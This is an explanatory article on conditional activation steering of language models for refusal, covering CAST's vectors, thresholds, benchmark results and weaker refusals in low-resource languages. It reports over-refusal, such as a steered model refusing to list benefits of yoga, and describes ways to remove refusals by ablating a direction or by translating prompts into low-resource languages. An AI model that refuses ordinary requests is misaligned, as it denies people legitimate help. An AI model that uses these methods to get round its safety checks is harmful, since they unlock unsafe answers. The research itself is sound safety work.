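# Conditional activation steering of language models and its transfer across languages

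## Activations, steering vectors and weaker refusals outside English

Conditional activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A trigger scores each incoming request using the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes the request. The score might indicate, for example, whether the request is harmful. If it passes a threshold, an intervention changes the activations so that the model refuses a request it would otherwise have complied with. Otherwise, the software leaves the activations unchanged.

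Most of the research behind conditional activation steering began with English prompts, but language models refuse harmful requests much less reliably in languages such as Amharic or Yoruba than in English. It therefore matters in practice whether a trigger and an intervention built in English still work in the languages where they are most needed.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the list has a few thousand entries. It then passes through a stack of a few dozen layers. Within each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token on its own. The layer does not overwrite the list. It adds its results to it:

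h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Later layers get all their information from the running total, so a change made at a middle layer affects every layer after it. The token position matters too. Chat software wraps each user message in a template that adds a few marker tokens after the message. When the model reaches those markers, it has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer, so they are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse.

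### Computing a direction and adding it

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The usual recipe for finding such a direction is a difference of averages. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

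To steer, add a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use a positive α to push the model towards refusal and a negative α to push it towards compliance. They add the vector at every prompt token and every generated token.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (5, 4) and (3, 6), with average (4, 5). Two harmless prompts give (2, 0) and (0, 2), with average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is the direction v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new harmless request has activation (2, 1). Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), into the region where the harmful prompts lie.

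The same vector can also be used to score activations. Dividing v by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying this entry by entry with an activation and adding the products gives the activation's projection onto the direction. The new request scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 before steering and 7.0 after it, compared with 6.4 for the average harmful prompt and 1.4 for the average harmless one. When v runs from harmless to harmful prompts, as here, it is called a harmfulness direction and the projection is a harmfulness score. Many triggers do little more than compare this score with a cut-off.

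Removal, or ablation, also uses the projection, by subtracting it from the activation so that no component along the direction remains. For example, subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is zero.

Values of α are not comparable between papers or between models. Some researchers keep v at its natural length, and others scale it to length 1, so α must be larger to have the same effect (5 instead of 1 in the example). Activations also differ in size between models.

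Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of adding a steering vector in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Attention uses scores, which set how much each earlier token counts, and values, which carry the information passed along from those tokens. When they froze all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect. The vector seems to work mainly by changing the values and hardly at all by changing the scores.

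### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position after the user's instruction. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

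The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the chosen direction at every layer and token reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga for physical health on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

This work is now dated, and its models are from 2023 and early 2024. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) had already shown that several independent directions can each control refusal, so a single refusal direction is better understood as one of several usable ones.

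### Why steering every input is of little use

The yoga answer shows the problem with unconditional steering, h′ = h + αv, which adds the same vector αv whatever the user asks. If αv is large enough, the model refuses every request.

Joad and colleagues measured this on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly 50% of each half. On Gemma-2-9B, strong steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals to 92–100% on the harmful prompts and 93–100% on the benign ones. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly for most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect on both kinds of prompt. Because the settings were deliberately strong and the starting point was artificial, these figures do not measure how much an ordinary deployment would lose. But the two refusal rates also rose together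 as the team increased the strength from weak settings, so lowering α does not avoid the problem, and neither does choosing a different refusal direction.

Steering needs a condition that determines when to apply it. Lee and colleagues (2024) added one for refusal in a method they called Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether such a method helps, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

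Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and the over-refusal rate is the percentage of harmless requests in a test that the model refuses. Refusal selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the over-refusal rate, in percentage points. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 88. A model that refuses everything or nothing has a selectivity of 0.

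Both measures concern the model's answers. The trigger alone is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three harmful prompts score 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7, and three harmless ones score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

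The AUROC calculation doesn't use a threshold. A trigger that fires on scores above 1.0 would catch two of the three harmful prompts. If every score fell by 1, perhaps because the prompts were now in another language, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the trigger would catch none of the harmful prompts.

### The gap in refusals between languages

The weakness of refusals outside English has been publicly known since the early chat models. Yong and colleagues (2023) got harmful output from GPT-4 by translating English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Deng and colleagues (2024) compared languages more systematically and found unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

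The most useful recent measurements for steering come from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). Aziz and colleagues gave three open models the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, mostly translated with Google Translate. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, including English and Japanese, each have a share above 1%. The seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi, have between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, have less than 0.1%.

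Refusal rates in percent, harmful prompts / harmless prompts:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

On average, refusals of harmful requests fall by half from the high-resource to the low-resource languages. Selectivity falls further, from about 87 points to 34, because over-refusal also rises. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 92.5% of the 600 answers checked. It more often mistook another kind of answer for a refusal than the reverse, so the true low-resource refusal rates may be a little lower.

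Results for individual languages can differ widely from the averages. Qwen refuses 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refuses 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals there are mostly indiscriminate. In Amharic it refuses 4.4% of harmful and 5.4% of harmless requests, a selectivity of −1. The amount of web text in a language does not determine the refusal rate on its own, since Gemma refuses 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili while Llama refuses only 57.0% in Japanese.

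The gap between languages is even wider in a second benchmark. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 other languages and counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose from about 8% in the best-resourced languages to over 70% in the less-resourced half of the benchmark. It reached 100% in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues' figures for the same model imply about 79%. Different prompts and a different judge probably account for much of that difference. The evidence that compliance is higher in less-resourced languages is solid, but the exact size of the gap is less certain. Researchers also disagree about whether the cause is a failure to recognise harm in these languages or a failure to refuse after recognising it.

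These are small models, and comparable figures for frontier models are hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses did not facilitate the harm, compared with 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, with its system prompt. These rates count safe redirections as well as refusals. Over-refusal was 0% and 0.34%, respectively. Anthropic pooled the seven languages, so there could be a gap between them that these figures don't show.

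*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* and other models of late 2025 (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives multilingual safety scores of 77.50% for GPT-5.2 and 67.00% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each score combines results from 18 languages, including English. Neither evaluation includes any of the six languages in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource group, where the open models do worst.

### Safety training in English only

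Models refuse unequally across languages partly because their safety training is unequal. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they use only a handful of high-resource ones. They hope that refusal learned in English carries over to other languages.

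Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested that hope with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction others had removed, and trained them to refuse again using different mixtures of languages. They use "low-resource" in a milder sense, for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals intact gave harmful answers 18.49% of the time in this group, compared with 2.02% in the high-resource group.

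English-only training was not enough for the 70-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 9.06% of the low-resource prompts and 19.80% of the Slovenian ones. Training on all 12 languages lowered the low-resource rate to 0.77%. Some of that drop may be due to the amount of data, since the 12-language set had twelve times as many examples as the English set. But quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on six high-resource languages, with six times as many examples as the English set, still left the rate at 5.18%.

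The 8-billion-parameter model does not fit the conclusion. Its harmful rate in the low-resource group was 3.29% after English-only training and 5.98% after training on all 12 languages, so English-only training did better by this measure. But after English-only training, the model answered far less often in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

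## How CAST uses a condition vector to decide when to steer

CAST computes two vectors from a model's activations. The condition vector, c, helps to recognise a kind of request, and the behaviour vector, v, changes the answer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, tested CAST mostly on open models that refused too little. Researchers who propose newer conditional methods often use it as a baseline.

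The whole method fits into one formula:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the vector projection of the activation h onto c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f is 1 if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. When f is 0, h′ equals h.

The two h's in the formula usually come from different layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Nous Research built on Llama 3, CAST checks for harmful requests at layer 7 and steers at layers 15 and 17 to 24. CAST computes a separate c and v for every layer, and the user picks which ones to use.

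### Contrasting prompts for the two vectors

For the condition "this request is harmful", Lee and colleagues started from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests in 45 categories. They had an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, write 90 new prompts for each category, 4,050 in all, modelled on the Sorry-Bench ones. They paired each new prompt with a harmless instruction drawn at random from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. One pair matches a request for a misogynistic insult with a question about which continent Tunisia is in.

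For each prompt, the software averages the model's activations across all tokens at each layer to represent the request as a whole. Lee and colleagues note that this average can reflect differences in prompt length, and that the last token's activations may work better when prompts are long.

The behaviour vector v comes from a different kind of pair. Lee and colleagues attached the openings of 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to each of 100 Alpaca instructions, making 10,000 pairs. In one pair, a request to explain dark matter is followed by the start of an apology in one half and by "Sure! Let me" in the other. The average now covers only the attached opening, or suffix. Because both halves contain the same instruction, v should reflect the difference between starting to refuse and starting to help, whatever the subject. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from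 harmful and harmless requests, so it could also reflect differences in subject matter.

The software library that Lee published with the paper simplifies this step by averaging over a fixed number of final tokens, equal to the length of the first refusal phrase in the list. For shorter phrases, the average therefore includes a few tokens from before the suffix.

### From pairs of activations to one direction

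CAST uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of the difference of averages described in the previous section. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, called the first principal component.

The software first centres each pair of harmful and harmless activations by subtracting their midpoint from both. If the two differ by d, they become d/2 and −d/2. PCA then finds the direction that maximises the sum of these points' squared projections.

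PCA often gives nearly the same direction as the difference of averages, but not always. Suppose three pairs have differences of (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, 0). The average difference is (2, 0), and every harmful prompt scores 2 higher than its partner along the first axis. But the squared differences add up to 12 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so PCA returns the second. Along that axis, one harmful prompt scores higher than its partner, one scores lower and one scores the same, so the axis is useless as a trigger. PCA works when the difference between the two groups is large compared with the variation within them.

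The way of centring affects this balance. Take any direction along which the groups' averages differ by Δ and the individual prompts vary around those averages with variances s₁² and s₂². With random pairs, the spread that PCA measures is:

- (Δ² + s₁² + s₂²)/4 after subtracting each pair's midpoint
- Δ²/4 + (s₁² + s₂²)/2 after subtracting one average over all prompts

Centring each pair separately therefore gives the difference between the groups twice as much relative weight. The paper is ambiguous because its formula fits pairwise centring, but the text beside it refers to the mean of all examples. According to Lee's change log, the centring was fixed in July 2025, and pairwise centring was added as the default a month later to bring results closer to the published ones. Replications of CAST that used the library before then may have had a weaker condition vector. *PatchBench* (2026),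 a benchmark for the side effects of changing activations, uses pairwise centring.

### What the similarity measures

The similarity in the formula compares h with its own projection, which is an unusual thing to do. Writing it out shows what it amounts to. The projection of h onto c is

proj_c h = ((c · h)/(c · c)) c

Its dot product with h is (c · h)²/|c|², and its length is |c · h|/|c|. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

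sim(h, proj_c h) = ((c · h)²/|c|²) / (|h| · |c · h|/|c|) = |c · h| / (|h| |c|)

The cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The angle between h and its projection is never more than 90 degrees, so the similarity is never negative. The score therefore measures how closely h lines up with c, and is the same whether h points along c or in the opposite direction.

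If c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the projection of h onto c is (3, 0). The dot product of h and its projection is 9, and their lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 9/15 = 0.6. If h = (−3, 4), the projection is (−3, 0), but the dot product is still 9 and the similarity is still 0.6. The ordinary cosine between h and c is 0.6 in the first case and −0.6 in the second.

In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection, computing sim(h, tanh(proj_c h)). This squeezes each entry of the projection into the range from −1 to 1, leaving small entries almost unchanged. It does not change the similarity in the example above, because the projection has only one non-zero entry. With c = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 4), the projection is h itself and the plain similarity is 1. After tanh, the projection is about (0.995, 0.999) and the similarity drops to 0.99. The only reason they give for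 this step is that it makes behaviour more predictable. With tanh, h and −h still get the same score.

Later papers often leave this out. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) and *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which both use CAST as a baseline, describe the check as the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector. *C-ΔΘ* ran the official code, so the omission should not affect its results. But a programmer who followed the description alone would implement a different check. An activation with a cosine of −0.3 scores 0.3 in the original and −0.3 in the simplified version, so with a threshold of 0.048 the two would make opposite decisions about whether to steer.

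### Why some triggers fire on low scores

In Hermes 2 Pro, harmful prompts score unexpectedly low on the condition vector for harm, and the trigger fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. Of the seven models in the main experiment, four have a trigger that fires above the threshold and three have one that fires below it.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to layers representing the same condition in different directions. The lost sign suggests a more specific explanation. The library orients c so that the harmful prompt has the larger projection in most pairs. But it centres the activations only when computing c, and the check uses the raw activation, so both groups can have negative cosines. If harmful prompts typically have a cosine of −0.03 and harmless ones −0.06, the harmful prompts have the larger cosine, but dropping the signs gives them the lower score, 0.03 against 0.06,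 so the trigger has to fire on low scores.

If the two groups were at −0.05 and 0.05, they would get identical scores and no threshold could separate them, even though c distinguishes them perfectly. CAST avoids such layers by trying many layers and keeping the one that works best.

The direction of the comparison also affects whether a trigger fires on unfamiliar input. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Hermes 2 Pro's activations, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. An activation unrelated to c would therefore tend to set off the Hermes trigger, which fires on low scores, but not the Qwen 1.5 1.8B trigger, which fires above 0.031. Real activations aren't random, so this is only a tendency, but *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that mathematics questions set off a CAST trigger that fires on low scores.

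### Choosing the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison

CAST chooses all three settings together by a grid search, which means trying every combination from a list. The criterion is the F1 score on a set of prompts whose labels are known:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts on which the trigger fires, FN is the number of harmful prompts on which it doesn't fire, and FP is the number of harmless prompts on which it fires. If the trigger fires on 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones, F1 is 180/200 = 0.9.

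The search is fairly quick because the model processes each prompt only once. The software stores the similarity at every layer, then tests the settings on the stored values. In the library's tutorial, which detects harmful requests with Hermes 2 Pro, the search tests more than 10,000 combinations in about ten minutes on one A100 GPU. The best combination, layer 7 with a threshold of 0.043, has an F1 of 0.917. This score is probably inflated because the tutorial reuses the prompts that produced the condition vector. *PatchBench* selects its settings on separate validation prompts, which is safer.

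F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, and the search uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the trigger in the example would catch 9 of them but also fire on 99 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.15. For most real traffic, the threshold that maximises F1 would be much stricter.

No single range of thresholds suits every model. Useful values for Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness trigger for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Lee and colleagues describe CAST as highly sensitive to these settings. They restricted the search to the first half of the layers, but for the small model Danube 3 they list layer 15 of 24, which is in the second half. Five of the other six triggers use layer 7 or 8, and Zephyr's uses layer 2.

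The layers and strength for the behaviour vector do not come from the grid search. Lee and colleagues found those by hand.

### A run from prompt to answer

A language model processes the entire prompt in its first pass and one new token in each later pass. CAST checks the condition only in the first pass. It averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens at the condition layer, computes the similarity and compares it with θ. If the condition holds, the library adds αv at the chosen layers in every later pass. By default, it also adds αv during the first pass, which is possible when the condition layer comes before the steered layers.

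CAST checks the prompt only once, which adds almost no computation. Because it doesn't check the answer, it can't start steering if a harmless-looking prompt leads the model to produce harmful text.

In *CAST*, a demonstration for IBM's steering toolkit, Lee, Padhi and colleagues show the scores for a trigger that makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions. The trigger checks the score at layer 7 and activates when it is below 0.038.

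| Request | Similarity | Trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about cats | 0.0416 | No |
| T-shirt design about the universe and mathematics | 0.0395 | No |
| Short story about a cat | 0.0394 | No |
| Short story about a dog | 0.0394 | No |
| AI and liability for medical malpractice | 0.0352 | Yes |
| Analysis of employment contracts | 0.0334 | Yes |
| Financial data in legal interpretation | 0.0303 | Yes |
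| Virtual assistant for contract law | 0.0296 | Yes |

All eight answers are correct, but the scores of the malpractice question and the nearest story differ by only 0.0042. The eight similarities correspond to angles between 87.6 and 88.3 degrees, so this kind of trigger relies on very slight deviations from a right angle. The grid search therefore needs fine steps. The library's default step of 0.01 would allow only two thresholds in this range, 0.03 and 0.04, and at 0.04 the model would refuse to write either story.

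In the code, the setting "larger" makes the trigger fire when the threshold is larger than the similarity, not when the similarity is larger than the threshold.

The demonstration also applies the same vector at the same strength without the condition. Hermes 2 Pro then refused or dodged the ordinary requests as well, often in broken English. When asked for the dialogue about cats, it replied that it was a bot and added "I can't ask you to do that". With the condition, its dialogue matched the unmodified model's word for word.

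### Results on harmful and harmless prompts

The main experiment used seven models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested each on 450 Sorry-Bench prompts and 500 Alpaca instructions that they had not used to build the vectors. They ran every model without steering, with unconditional steering and with CAST.

Refusal rates in percent, harmful prompts / harmless prompts, with CAST's refusal selectivity in the last column:

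| Model | No steering | Unconditional steering | CAST | Selectivity with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 | 88.5 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 68.0 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 | 80.2 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 | 81.4 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 | 80.9 |
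| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 | 83.5 |

Unconditional steering reduces selectivity to 6 points or less in six of the seven models. CAST keeps most of the refusals that steering adds on harmful prompts and almost none of those it adds on harmless ones. Over-refusal rises most in Zephyr, from 0.2% to 6.8%. For comparison, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained for safety, reach selectivities of 85.4 and 74.2 on the same prompts without steering. CAST also restores many of the refusals that NeuralDaredevil's makers had removed by ablation.

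These rates combine the performance of the trigger and the intervention, which Lee and colleagues do not report separately for the test prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, a rough estimate is possible if we assume the trigger was equally likely to miss prompts that the model would have refused anyway and prompts that it would not have. The drop from 98.0% to 83.3% then implies that the trigger missed about 19% of harmful prompts, and the same calculation gives false alarms on about 1.5% of harmless ones. The trigger is therefore the weaker part for Hermes 2 Pro. For Danube 3, the behaviour vector is a large part of the problem, because even steering on every prompt made the model refuse only 77.1% of harmful requests.

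The test may have been easier than real use, because Mixtral wrote the training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts and the test prompts also came from Sorry-Bench. The test prompts were worded differently but shared the training prompts' categories and style, and many probably closely resembled prompts in the training set. This overlap also biases the comparison with the Llama models in CAST's favor, since Meta may have trained them to a different definition of harm.

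The harmless prompts were also easy negatives, meaning they looked nothing like the harmful ones. A request to disperse water from a tree-watering device differs from a request for a slur in vocabulary, tone and subject as well as in harm. A trigger could therefore do well on this test by detecting one of those other differences instead of harm.

An answer counted as a refusal if a small classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of 27 words and phrases. The list includes "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "violence", "consequences" and "harm". An answer that helped plan a burglary but mentioned that burglary is illegal would have counted as a refusal. A plain text search for "harm" also matches "pharmacy". The refusal rates on harmful prompts are therefore probably too high, both with and without steering. The difference between CAST and unconditional steering on harmless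 prompts is too large for such overcounting to explain.

### Moving and reversing the threshold

The threshold controls how readily CAST steers, a property that Lee and colleagues call modulation. Given the scores in the legal demonstration, lowering the threshold from 0.038 to 0.034 would let the malpractice question through, while raising it to 0.040 would add refusals for the two stories and the T-shirt design. The user can change the threshold without recomputing either vector. Lee and colleagues showed this effect but did not study it further, and used the thresholds from the grid search throughout.

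Switching the comparison between "below θ" and "above θ" makes CAST steer exactly the prompts it previously left unsteered. "Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" calls this property duality. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones would then refuse the harmless ones and leave the harmful ones unsteered. This reversal isn't useful when the condition describes harm, but it is useful when the condition describes something the model should do.

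As Lee and colleagues added training prompts, performance soon levelled off, while the time needed to extract the vector kept growing in proportion to the number of prompts. They suggest that CAST depends on concepts the model already represents, and that a modest number of well-chosen examples is enough to find them. If they are right, adding data will not produce a good condition vector for a concept that the model represents badly.

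### Combining conditions

Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation, because a single condition for "harmful" is too coarse. An operator may want a model to refuse legal questions, which are harmless, or to refuse hate speech but discuss crime.

They had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca instructions to fit each category while keeping the first word and the sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for three aspects of copyright law, three actions for a heist or three factors in digestive health. Each category had 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts. To build a condition vector, they contrasted the target category with the other four categories and the original instructions, repeating the 700 target prompts five times so that both sides had 3,500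 prompts.

These contrasts are fairer than the one between Sorry-Bench and Alpaca, since a trigger can't succeed just by detecting the form of the request. They also seem harder, as the best F1 in the materials for Hermes 2 Pro is 0.829 for the legal condition and 0.917 for harm.

With several condition vectors, f can test more than one thing. To refuse if either of two conditions holds:

f = 1 if sim(h, proj_a h) > θ_a or sim(h, proj_b h) > θ_b, and 0 otherwise

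Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. With the paper's settings for Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks for crime planning at layer 3, legal opinions at layer 4 and hate speech at layer 7. Lee and colleagues used rules that join conditions with "or" to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse legal and health questions in addition to what it already refused, while still answering ordinary requests. The library also accepts rules with "and", but if a rule mixes "and" with "or", it treats every "and" as "or".

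An "or" rule can fire wrongly when any one of its conditions does, so if two conditions each fire wrongly on 3% of requests, the combination fires wrongly on up to 6%. An "and" rule is more likely to miss requests it should catch, because a single missed condition stops it from firing.

Rules can also suppress refusals by subtracting v when a condition holds. Lee and colleagues suppressed refusals for some categories and added them for others in the same model. This worked less well than only adding refusals, because a prompt can meet both a condition for adding v and one for subtracting it.

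### Restricting a model to one subject

A company might want a health assistant that answers only health questions. It cannot write a condition for every other subject, but with duality it needs only one. It builds the condition vector for health, reverses the comparison, and steers the model towards refusal whenever a request does not look like a health question.

This rule also covers subjects that nobody anticipated. Lee and colleagues tested it on four categories not used for any vector (gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware), and the restricted models refused those too. The rule only checks whether a request lacks the features of the permitted subject, so it can block a malware request without identifying it as malware.

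How well CAST restricts a model to one subject depends on the subject. Restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse more requests from other categories than restricting it to legal opinions did. To explain this, Lee and colleagues measured how far apart the categories are in meaning. They used a separate model to turn sentences into vectors, then took the average cosine distance between the target category's training prompts and the test prompts of all the others. The more distant the target category was, the more the refusal rate for other categories rose. Requests for legal opinions overlap with requests about crime or money, while hate speech is more distinct. The correlation is based on only a handful of categories, but it makes sense for a method that draws one boundary along one direction. For most categories, CAST also did better than instructing the model in the prompt to stay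 on the subject.

### English prompts only

Lee and colleagues report tests only in English. The prompts they print, the answer openings used to build the behaviour vector, and the phrases in the refusal detector are all in English. Other researchers later ran tests in low-resource languages.

The way the vectors are built gives some reason to hope that they will transfer across languages. Both prompts in each pair are in English, so when the software centres the pair, whatever their activations share because of the language should largely cancel out. There is then no obvious reason for c or v to point towards English.

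The check lacks this protection because it uses the raw activation, including the parts that reflect the language, and divides by the activation's full length. With a third number added, the earlier example becomes c = (1, 0, 0) and h = (3, 4, 0), which still scores 0.6. If the same request in another language has the activation (3, 4, 5), its component along c is still 3, so the model represents the condition as strongly as before. But the length of h grows from 5 to about 7.1, and the score falls to 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, a trigger that fires on high scores would now miss the request. A trigger that fires on low scores would start to fire wrongly on requests that it had correctly ignored in English.

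## Triggers built from probes, neighbours and learned features

CAST reduces each condition to a single direction and then discards the sign of the projection onto it, but neither step is necessary. Other researchers have built triggers from small classifiers, stored examples and features learned by a second neural network. Their triggers also differ in whether they detect harm or an inclination to refuse, and in which tokens they use.

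### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The usual kind, logistic regression, multiplies the activation h by a vector of learned weights w, adds a learned number b, and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The trigger fires when p is above a threshold. If w is the harmfulness direction from the first section's example, (0.6, 0.8), and b = −4, then the harmless request with activation (2, 1) gives w · h + b = −2 and p = 0.12. The average harmful prompt gives 2.4 and p = 0.92.

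Training adjusts w and b to make −log p small for harmful prompts and −log(1 − p) small for harmless ones. Training uses the labels, so it finds a direction that separates the two groups, even if the prompts vary more along some other direction. In the previous section's example, where PCA picked the useless second axis, a probe would put its weight on the first. A probe also keeps the sign of the projection, and b absorbs any constant offset, so the probe avoids the problem that makes some CAST triggers fire on low scores. But b fits the offset in the training prompts and doesn't adjust if another language shifts the activations.

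Probes need very little compute. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on one activation needs about 4,000 multiplications, while the model needs about 8 billion to process one token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its best probes, which are more elaborate, use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model judge the same prompt.

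### Voting by nearest neighbours

A single direction can fail when a group of prompts forms several clusters. Suppose harmful activations lie near (3, 1) and (1, 3), and harmless ones near (2, 2). The average harmful activation is also (2, 2), and no straight line separates the groups, so an average direction and a linear probe both fail. A nearest-neighbour trigger would still correctly classify a new harmful activation at (3.1, 0.9), because its nearest neighbours are all harmful.

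K-CAST, which Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, relies on such neighbours. It stores the activation of every training example with a label y of +1 or −1. For a new input, it finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and adds up their labels. The sign of the sum, ŷ, sets the direction of steering:

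h′ = h − ŷαv

In this form, K-CAST steers every input and varies only the direction. It would act as an on-off trigger if it steered when ŷ = 1 and left h unchanged otherwise.

Valentino and colleagues had models judge whether syllogisms were logically valid, a task in which models tend to accept arguments that merely sound plausible. Llama 3.2 3B was right 77.79% of the time without steering, 81.04% with an adapted version of CAST and 92.60% with K-CAST. Qwen 2.5 3B stayed between 85% and 86% in all three conditions. Llama's higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that it reasons better. The vote predicts validity, which is the answer the model has to give, so accuracy can rise simply because the vote is right and the steering pushes the model towards it.

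The search takes more computation than a probe, but still only about 7 million multiplications for 2,400 stored examples of 3,072 numbers each.

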